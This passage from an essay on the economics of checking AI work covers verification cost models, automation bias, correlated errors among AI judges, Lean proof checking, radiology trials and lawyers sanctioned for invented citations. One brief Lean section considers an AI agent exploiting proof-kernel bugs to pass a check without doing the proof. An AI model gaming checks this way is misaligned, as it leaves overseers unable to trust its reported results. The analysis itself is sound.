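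Quick feedback also makes it less valuable to know in advance which ideas to try. The model doesn't capture this, because in it every opportunity is worth pursuing and nobody has to choose. In practice, choosing well saves the expense of testing ideas that fail. Suppose one idea in ten works. An expert who always picks it saves at most $90 compared with testing all ten if each test costs $10, and up to $90 million if each costs $10 million. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods, so an expert who could choose among them in advance would have been of little use.

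Judgment about what to try should therefore gain most where tests are slow, expensive or impossible to undo, as with clinical trials or new factories. The same applies to some AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that work on many of the field's important questions is so hard to supervise that both people and AI agents could miss serious errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

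Judgment in the original sense, deciding how much an outcome matters, is harder to replace with better forecasts, but it is also less likely to earn a wage. Because the baker owns the bakery, she decides how bad it would be to poison a customer, and that takes no rare skill. An employee who makes that decision for her is mostly predicting what she would want, and AI can learn to predict that too.

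Employers also have to recognise good judgment before they will pay extra for it. That is easy with a trader whose profits they can count, but much harder with a research director whose choices take ten years to prove right or wrong, especially if other experts agree about proposals only slightly more than half the time.

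## Why might checking AI's work become the scarce skill?

If an agent drafts a hundred contracts overnight, somebody still has to check whether each one is correct and does what was wanted. This is called verification, and it may take far longer than the drafting did. The scarce checkers in the report-writing example earned $250 an hour, but real checkers may earn less, since employers can skip the check and AI may learn to do it.

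### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will hold back the economy once AI can do most cognitive work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task.) They compare two costs for each task. In the simplest version of their model, the first is

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × stored knowledge)

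This cost falls as companies build data centres and collect data. The second is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

Some programming mistakes show up in milliseconds because the code won't run, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent. Experts can check work faster because they can often foresee how something will turn out, but they also charge more. If twice the experience halves the time a check takes, an expert who charges two and a half times as much as a colleague costs 25 percent more per check.

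In Catalini and colleagues' model, agents can do a task cheaply if automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to check it if verifying it costs less than the "verification budget", the most anyone will pay to be sure of the result. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply (m_A) minus the share that people can afford to check (m_H).

The two tests divide work into four zones. The examples here are invented.

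| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for AI** | Safe industrial zone: putting a list of dates into a calendar | Runaway risk zone: planning savings for a retirement thirty years away |
| **Expensive for AI** | Human artisan zone: fixing a leaking tap | Pure tacit zone: bringing up a teenager |

The gap can understate the problem. Suppose that out of ten tasks, four are in the safe zone, three in the risk zone, two in the artisan zone and one in the tacit zone. AI can cheaply do seven and people can afford to check six, so the gap is only one task. But all three tasks in the risk zone are cheap to hand to AI and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in the artisan zone can offset those in the risk zone in this way, though they expect automation to spread so far that the difference stops mattering.

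They also expect the gap to widen. In the simple model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply, until it can do all of them. Human experience grows slowly, and it may shrink if AI takes the entry-level jobs where people gain it.

### Scarce does not have to mean well paid

Catalini and colleagues treat human steering and checking as a complement to measurable work, including AI work that people can afford to check. If the two carry equal weight and the amount of measurable work quadruples, another hour of steering and checking adds twice as much to the economy's effective labour as before. This apparent benefit to checkers follows directly from the formula they chose for combining the two.

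The theory also has no estimates to support it. Catalini and colleagues take the wage and the verification budget as given, so their model can't predict what a checker will earn or how large the gap is today. If checkers become more expensive while the budget stays the same, employers start using some AI output without checking it. That limits how far scarcity can raise a checker's pay, even when the unchecked work harms other people.

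Two of the model's assumptions seem too strong. The cost formula multiplies the expert's wage by the whole time until mistakes show, because she remains liable for the outcome throughout. But an investor can wait for fifty companies at once, so waiting ten years doesn't take ten years of work. The model also counts any check a machine can do, such as running a standard test on a program, as execution instead of verification, so verification stays human partly by definition, and the amount left for people could become quite small.

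### One worker, three ways of doing a task

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is about the whole economy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single worker who can do a task without AI, give it to AI and trust the result, or give it to AI and check the result.

With their default numbers, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand and AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs her 6. The employer has more at stake, gaining 14 from success and losing 12 from failure, and bears only 30 percent of the cost of her effort. If p is the chance of success, then

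value to the worker = 8p − 6(1 − p) − effort

value to the employer = 14p − 12(1 − p) − 0.3 × effort

Doing the task by hand takes 5 × (1 − efficiency) in effort, which is 2.5 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5. The task is then worth 6 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 2 to her and 10.5 − 3 − 0.75 = 6.75 to her employer, who requires at least 6.4. If she gives it to AI and doesn't check the result, she spends no effort, and the task is worth 5.2 − 2.1 = 3.1 to her but only 9.1 − 4.2 = 4.9 to her employer.

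Whether she checks depends on how good she is at it. If she puts in checking effort s, between 0 and 1, the share of AI's errors she catches is

1 − 1/(1 + 2 × reliability × s)

When she catches an error, she redoes the task by hand, which has a 75 percent chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8. That chance is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for the effort. Since AI fails 35 percent of the time, catching every error would be worth an average of 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task to her.

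A weak checker has a reliability of 0.1. Even her first bit of effort, which is the most productive, brings in only 2 × 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.56 per unit, and she would need at least 1 per unit to make checking worthwhile. So she doesn't check, even though she isn't lazy or overconfident. She still prefers AI to working by hand, but the employer gets 4.9 instead of 6.75.

A strong checker has a reliability of 1, so her first bit of effort brings in 5.6 per unit. She keeps adding effort until another unit brings in only 1, which happens when 5.6/(1 + 2s)² = 1, or s ≈ 0.68. At that point she catches about 58 percent of AI's errors.

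| | By hand | AI, weak checker | AI, strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Effort, including redone work | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Value to the employer | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The two workers are equally good at the task, so before AI the employer had no reason to pay one more than the other. With AI, the strong checker is worth 3.6 more than the weak one. That difference falls to about 1.7 if the employer can make the weak checker go back to working by hand.

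### Why behaviour jumps

At an efficiency of 0.5, checking increases smoothly with skill. A worker starts to check once her reliability passes about 0.18, meets the employer's requirement at about 0.32, and does better than she would by hand at about 0.37.

The decision to use AI at all changes much more abruptly. Each task she hands over without checking saves her the effort of doing it but lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss to her of 1.4. Both amounts are the same for every task, so if handing over one task is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too. A weak checker therefore works entirely by hand if her efficiency is slightly above 0.72, where the effort is just under 1.4, and leaves everything to AI if it is slightly below. The two options are almost equally good for her at that point, but switching to AI lowers the value to her employer from about 7.1 to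 4.9.

Better AI can make a worker who is weak at checking less valuable to her employer. For example, when AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, a weak checker with an efficiency of 0.8 works by hand and is worth 7.2 to her employer. If AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, she switches to AI without checking, and her value falls to 6.2. It recovers to 7.5 when AI reaches 75 percent and is as good as she is. Getting better at checking can also lower her value. With AI at 65 percent, she switches from working by hand to using AI with some checking once her reliability passes about 0.35, and her employer loses about 0.2.

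The change is abrupt only if every task is equally easy to hand over. When Huang and colleagues make each additional task harder to hand over, the worker delegates only part of her work and the change is gradual, though workers who are weak at checking still delegate too much.

In the model, however, checking may not stay valuable. With an efficiency of 0.5 and the same stakes, even the strong checker stops checking once AI succeeds about 94 percent of the time, because too few errors remain to justify the effort. She is then worth no more than the weak checker. If the stakes are ten times higher for her, she keeps checking until AI succeeds about 99.5 percent of the time. Skill at checking should therefore hold its value longest where a rare mistake does serious damage and the checker is held responsible for it.

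Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the size of the gap between the two workers means little. They also show how to fit the model to data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. They calculate that the clinician caught about 9 percent of AI's errors, but that figure is based on the clinician getting just one more case right than AI did alone.

### Could AI do the checking?

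The main objection is that AI will check AI's work, as it often does already. The company that planned to hire 90 percent fewer reviewers had given document checks to an AI agent. A model can check every document for what it would cost to have a person check only a few.

Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check. A company that relies on them would record more checked work while more errors got through. Their model includes a "correlation penalty" for these shared blind spots, but they assume the penalty is large instead of measuring it.

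*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models graded other models' answers, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

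Forecasting may exaggerate the problem of shared errors, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used a task closer to ordinary checking, in which models judged whether claims were true. It compared the errors that pairs of models made on the same claims, using 15 models from five families, and found an average correlation of about 0.25.

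The difference matters a lot in practice. Suppose each of two AI checkers misses 20 percent of errors. The share that both miss is

0.2² + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 8 percent get past both, so the second checker is still well worth having. At a correlation of 0.77, about 16 percent do, so the second checker adds little.

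The evidence suggests that using models from different companies does not solve this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot. If every model misses the same 5 percent of errors, adding models cannot bring the share of missed errors below 5 percent.

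In the same study, reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The improvement came from better accuracy, since the models' errors were at least as correlated with this method as with their answers.

So a person can be a worse checker than AI and still be worth hiring. Suppose the first AI checker misses 20 percent of errors, and the employer can add either an equally accurate second AI whose misses have a 0.77 correlation with the first's, or a person who misses half of all errors. If the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, only 10 percent of errors get past both, compared with 16 percent for the two AIs. The 10 percent figure is optimistic because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. But the example suggests that employers should value human checkers for catching errors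 that AI misses, though they don't usually test for this when hiring.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Blind spots matter much less when a machine can check work against exact rules. Mathematics is the best example. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step in the same way, regardless of how the proof was written or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

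Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement of a theorem is right, in principle it matters only that a proof exists, not what is in it. The difficulty used to be the amount of work a proof took. The engineers who proved the correctness of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and building it. AI can now do much of this work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers in Lean.

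In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the 722 papers covered 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

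About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the three withdrawn papers did not. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean, since the three papers shared one error and most of the papers had no Lean code. The better argument for Lean is that its kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

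The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. AI made this more worrying in 2026 because it became very good at finding such bugs, and an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that are unlikely to share the same faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, with a proof that the checker is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so some circularity remains. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language, since the programs that run the two versions are very unlikely to have the same bug. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics,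 appeared in November, mathematicians used the new checker to help confirm it.

AI checking AI works well here. The checkers apply exact rules, and their developers took trouble to make them fail in different ways.

### Who checks the specification?

Lean's kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

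Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it, so people tend to notice mistakes that make a theorem false. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and people mistake the result for the one they intended to prove.

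For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

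For a Lean expert, comparing the two is usually easy, but it gets hard when the statement rests on definitions that nobody has checked. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. To understand what the code proves, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes a false statement very unlikely, but the statement could still be weaker than the real theorem.

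*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that rushing to put everything into Lean would probably do lasting damage. Bad definitions seem especially risky because later theorems build on them.

Few other kinds of work have a specification as exact as a theorem. A program that compresses files comes close, since a machine can test whether unpacking a file returns the original. A machine can also check that a company's accounts balance, but it can't confirm from the accounts alone that the goods on an invoice arrived. Business strategy has hardly any specification, and a rise in the share price the next year wouldn't prove the strategy right.

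Employers can write rubrics for work that falls in between. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge at grading against such rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Both kinds of judge may have applied the rubric literally while the human graders followed unwritten conventions. The human graders may also have disagreed among themselves, in which case some of the "errors" may not be errors.

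If unwritten conventions are the problem, someone who knows them can write them into the rubric, and AI can then do more of the grading. This is skilled work, but the employer pays for it once and can use the result thousands of times. Automation can also greatly reduce human checking in mathematics, where a referee used to spend weeks following a proof line by line. With a Lean proof built on trusted definitions, the referee may only need to read a few lines and decide whether they state the right theorem. This requires knowing both Lean and the field. People who know both are scarce for now, but each result needs very little of their time.

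## How well do people check AI's work?

People who are skilled at checking AI's work will keep earning higher pay only if their checking improves results. An employer who learns that her reviewers miss most mistakes has little reason to keep paying them, even if reviewers are scarce.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests didn't prove the code was right, but they still handed in flawed code in 43 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of those, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Only seven of the 36 called themselves advanced programmers, so professionals might do better.

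### Following the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook problems the machine didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Dratsch and co-authors. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

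| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A smaller study tested how often ten British breast-screening readers caught cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate for these cancers was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

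The danger is probably smaller in ordinary practice than these numbers suggest. Real screening software is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. The problem also isn't specific to machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

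Incentives may explain some of the bias too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine that did used online pieceworkers with no stake in the answer. Employers could fix a lack of incentive by paying for good checking. But Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task, so incentives probably don't explain all of it.

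### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in people who label data for AI systems. In one condition, only a tenth of the items were the kind the labelers were looking for, and they missed more than half of those.

At that point, adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't help. If three reviewers each miss 55 percent of errors independently, the majority misses about 57 percent.

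Even a checker whose attention never slips becomes more expensive per error found as AI improves:

cost per error found = cost of one check / (error rate × share of errors caught)

Suppose checking a report costs $100, as in the earlier drafting example.

| Reports with an error | Share of errors caught | Reports read per error found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 12.5 | $1,250 |
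| 1 in 100 | 80% | 125 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 250 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2,500 | $250,000 |

If checking a report costs $100, an error does $20,000 of damage, and one report in a hundred has an error, it pays to hire a checker who catches 80 percent of errors but not one who catches 40 percent. If only one report in a thousand has an error, even a perfect checker isn't worth hiring, because finding each error would cost $100,000.

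False alarms also add to the work of checking. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, if ten outputs in a thousand are wrong, reviewers will catch about four of them and raise 99 objections to correct work, and someone will have to settle all of these objections.

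Better AI can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Most studies of people working with AI compare them with people working without it. An employer also needs to know whether people working with AI do better than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their 2026 review, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. Both reviews measure differences in standard deviations.

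| Performance of people with AI | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with people alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, whether combining people and AI helped depended mostly on which was better at the task. Where people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

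*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested the problem might be going away. The 2026 review makes that less likely, although only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

In a trial by Goh and co-authors that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

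Where AI is already better than people at a decision, giving a person the final say tends to make decisions worse on average. This will apply to more jobs as AI overtakes people at more tasks. However, employers often hire checkers to prevent a few very expensive mistakes, and average scores are a poor measure of how well they do that. A reviewer who spoils several good decisions but prevents one disaster may still be worth her salary.

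### What radiologists did in the Swedish trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it. False alarms were equally common in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance.

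*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the radiologists worked. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. With AI, the software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one read each of the others. They first looked at the images without the AI's marks, then looked again with the marks if the score was 8 or higher. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

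This procedure avoids some of the problems in the experiments. The radiologists examined the images themselves before they saw what the AI had marked, though they already knew the risk score. A mark is also easy to check, because the radiologist can look at that spot again. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helped with detection, while GPT-4 didn't help with diagnosis, where its answers take about as much reasoning to check as to make.

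The scores also directed the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening were in the top tenth of scores. If 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and 90 percent of those cancers are in the top tenth, about one in 19 examinations in that group shows cancer, compared with one in 1,500 among the rest.

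In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 83,231 readings to find 203 cancers without AI and 46,345 readings to find 244 with it. That is 410 readings per cancer without AI and 190 with it. Each reading became about twice as productive, but the number of readings fell by 44 percent. The drop probably won't put radiologists out of work soon in the many countries that are short of them.

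The trial shows that AI can replace many second readings. But it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed to the 80.5 percent or what the remaining human reading is worth.

Screening programmes in Germany and Denmark also found more cancers with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, though neither study was randomised.

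### Code and court filings

AI already competes with programmers at checking code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs in software projects. The best one caught 79.6 percent of the bugs people found before the code was merged into the project, and 64.2 percent of those people found only afterwards. It did worse on minor bugs and on those that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

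The study concludes that people are still needed because AI misses more than a fifth of the bugs that people find. That is reasonable, but the test included only bugs that somebody had found, so it can't count those that AI would catch and people never would. The bugs found after the code was merged had already got past whatever checks came before, so a human reviewer working alone would also miss many.

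Reviewers can also distrust AI in unhelpful ways. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 students and 14 professionals choose between pairs of AI-written fixes for security flaws. They then falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes, and some switched to it. Distrust of AI is no substitute for understanding the code, though most participants ignored the label and the study measured preferences rather than success at finding errors.

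Preventing some of the worst failures in law takes little expertise. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number is growing each year despite court sanctions. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. Many of these filers presumably lacked the time, access or inclination to check, so more skill would have made little difference.

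Liu and colleagues also tested AI on excerpts with planted citation errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, which a person still had to sort out.

Checking and fixing AI's work can take more time than AI saves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers doing office tasks with tools of their choice. Using AI to help with their usual way of working made them 24.3 percent faster, but handing the work over to AI made them 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and fix the results. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date.

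### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2022 critique by the policy scholar Ben Green, who examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. For example, an agency might buy unreliable software and reassure the public that an official makes every decision, even if that official approves nearly everything and makes the public no safer.

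Green's argument is strong against rules that only require somebody to be present, but weaker against human oversight in general, because the Swedish trial shows that a well-designed combination of people and AI can do better than the system it replaces.

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for how well people and machines perform together. A rule might specify what share of errors the team must catch, how often reviewers must step in when something goes wrong, and how much unassisted practice reviewers need, just as airlines require pilots to practice flying manually. The Swedish researchers set a similar standard for their trial, which could continue only if radiologists with AI found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

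Employers can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the outputs she checks. Without planted errors, if one output in a hundred is wrong, she would have to read about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors. Even then, the result would be imprecise. If she catches 16 of the 20, or 80 percent, her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. If she catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent.

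Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. But if the employer plants errors only during an audit, the audit will probably overstate how well reviewers do the rest of the year. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones AI makes. And a standard needs a limit on false alarms, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

A rule that requires human review creates jobs for reviewers even if they catch no errors. Under a performance standard, employers have a reason to pay more for reviewers who catch more errors, and to stop using reviewers if AI can meet the standard alone.

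### When a human checker is worth paying for

Good checking takes time and effort. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the mistake, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. An employer who pays reviewers by the document should therefore expect them to approve too much faulty work.

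Checkers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor who reviews an AI-written note of her own consultation remembers what the patient said. *For the record*, a review of medical speech software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are especially hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes tools that show lawyers what a summary may have left out or made up. Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

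Feedback helps, but its effect may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. The share of hidden mistakes they dealt with then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the improvement. People dealt with 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the AI had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one visible failure doesn't keep people careful for long.

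Knowing the subject matters as well. Beginner programmers dealt with 17 percent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, though they still followed many. So an employer looking for someone to check AI-written code should probably choose the better programmer over the more practised AI user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that years of overseeing AI may weaken that expertise.

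The employer mostly controls how much time a checker has, what information she can see and whether she learns about her mistakes. The checker herself brings knowledge of the subject, so that knowledge is what can earn her higher pay. But an expert with five minutes per document and no access to the sources may catch few more errors than a novice, and an employer who never measures the share of errors each one catches cannot tell which of them deserves more pay.

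## When will customers or the law insist on a person?

If the law requires a person to sign the work, an employer has to keep a human reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors. Employers may also keep staff whom AI could replace because customers want to deal with a person. In both cases, they are paying partly for the worker to be human, regardless of how well the worker does the task. But anyone can meet that requirement, so it raises pay only where something else limits who can fill the role, such as a licence, a reputation or a skill.

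### Someone to punish

In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. One of them had signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, according to *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's briefs, and no lawyer read the cases they cited. The firm said it had banned AI and told the graduates to check their citations.

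The judges said this was no excuse. A lawyer who signs and files a false brief breaks the rules, whether the mistake came from AI, a junior or himself, because by signing he attests that he has reviewed the filing and is responsible for it. The penalty was heavy mainly because the two lawyers kept passing the inventions off as typing errors. Because of this rule, the firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief.

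Clients, courts and licensing bodies have different reasons for wanting somebody to answer for the work. A client who loses money through bad advice wants somebody to sue. A court wants lawyers to fear a penalty enough to check their own work, since judges can't check everything and the other side may not either. In this case, the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. A licensing body wants to be able to remove people from the profession.

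Losing the right to practise is a serious threat because one suspension can lead to others. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended a lawyer's suspension to cover practice before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. The lawyer, who had signed the brief, had argued that a duty to disclose or verify would be enough. Courts cannot threaten AI in this way because it has no career to lose.

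Invented citations have kept spreading despite penalties. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material grew from 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 in October 2026, according to the company Vaquill. In one Mississippi dispute, both sides cited invented cases and the judge removed all four lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe. Many more lawyers now use AI, and judges have learned to look for the mistakes, so the count could have risen even if penalties do deter lawyers.

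Taking responsibility for a brief requires more skill than checking that the cases exist. The Ninth Circuit thought that subtler mistakes, where a real case doesn't support the claim it's cited for, could be more dangerous in the long run. Finding them requires reading the case and understanding the law.

### The price of a signature

The least a careful professional should accept for signing a piece of work is roughly

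lowest fee = hours of checking × hourly rate + chance of an error × chance it comes to light × penalty

Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer four hours at $100 an hour, and getting caught with a serious error costs her $200,000 in lost income. If she signs without reading, one brief in 20 contains an error, compared with one in 1,000 if she checks.

| Chance that an error comes to light | Lowest fee with checking | Lowest fee without checking |
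|---|---|---|
| 2% | $404 | $200 |
| 50% | $500 | $5,000 |

When errors are rarely discovered, lawyers who sign without reading can charge less than those who check. Once the chance of discovery passes about 4 percent, checking is cheaper. A lawyer who can do the same check in two hours would then have an advantage. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, she could accept $300, so if her competitors charge $500, she can earn up to $200 more than her minimum.

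That $200 is a reward for skill. The part of the fee that covers the risk of punishment isn't really a gain, since it only offsets her expected loss.

### Blame without control

People sometimes take the blame for a system they could hardly control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

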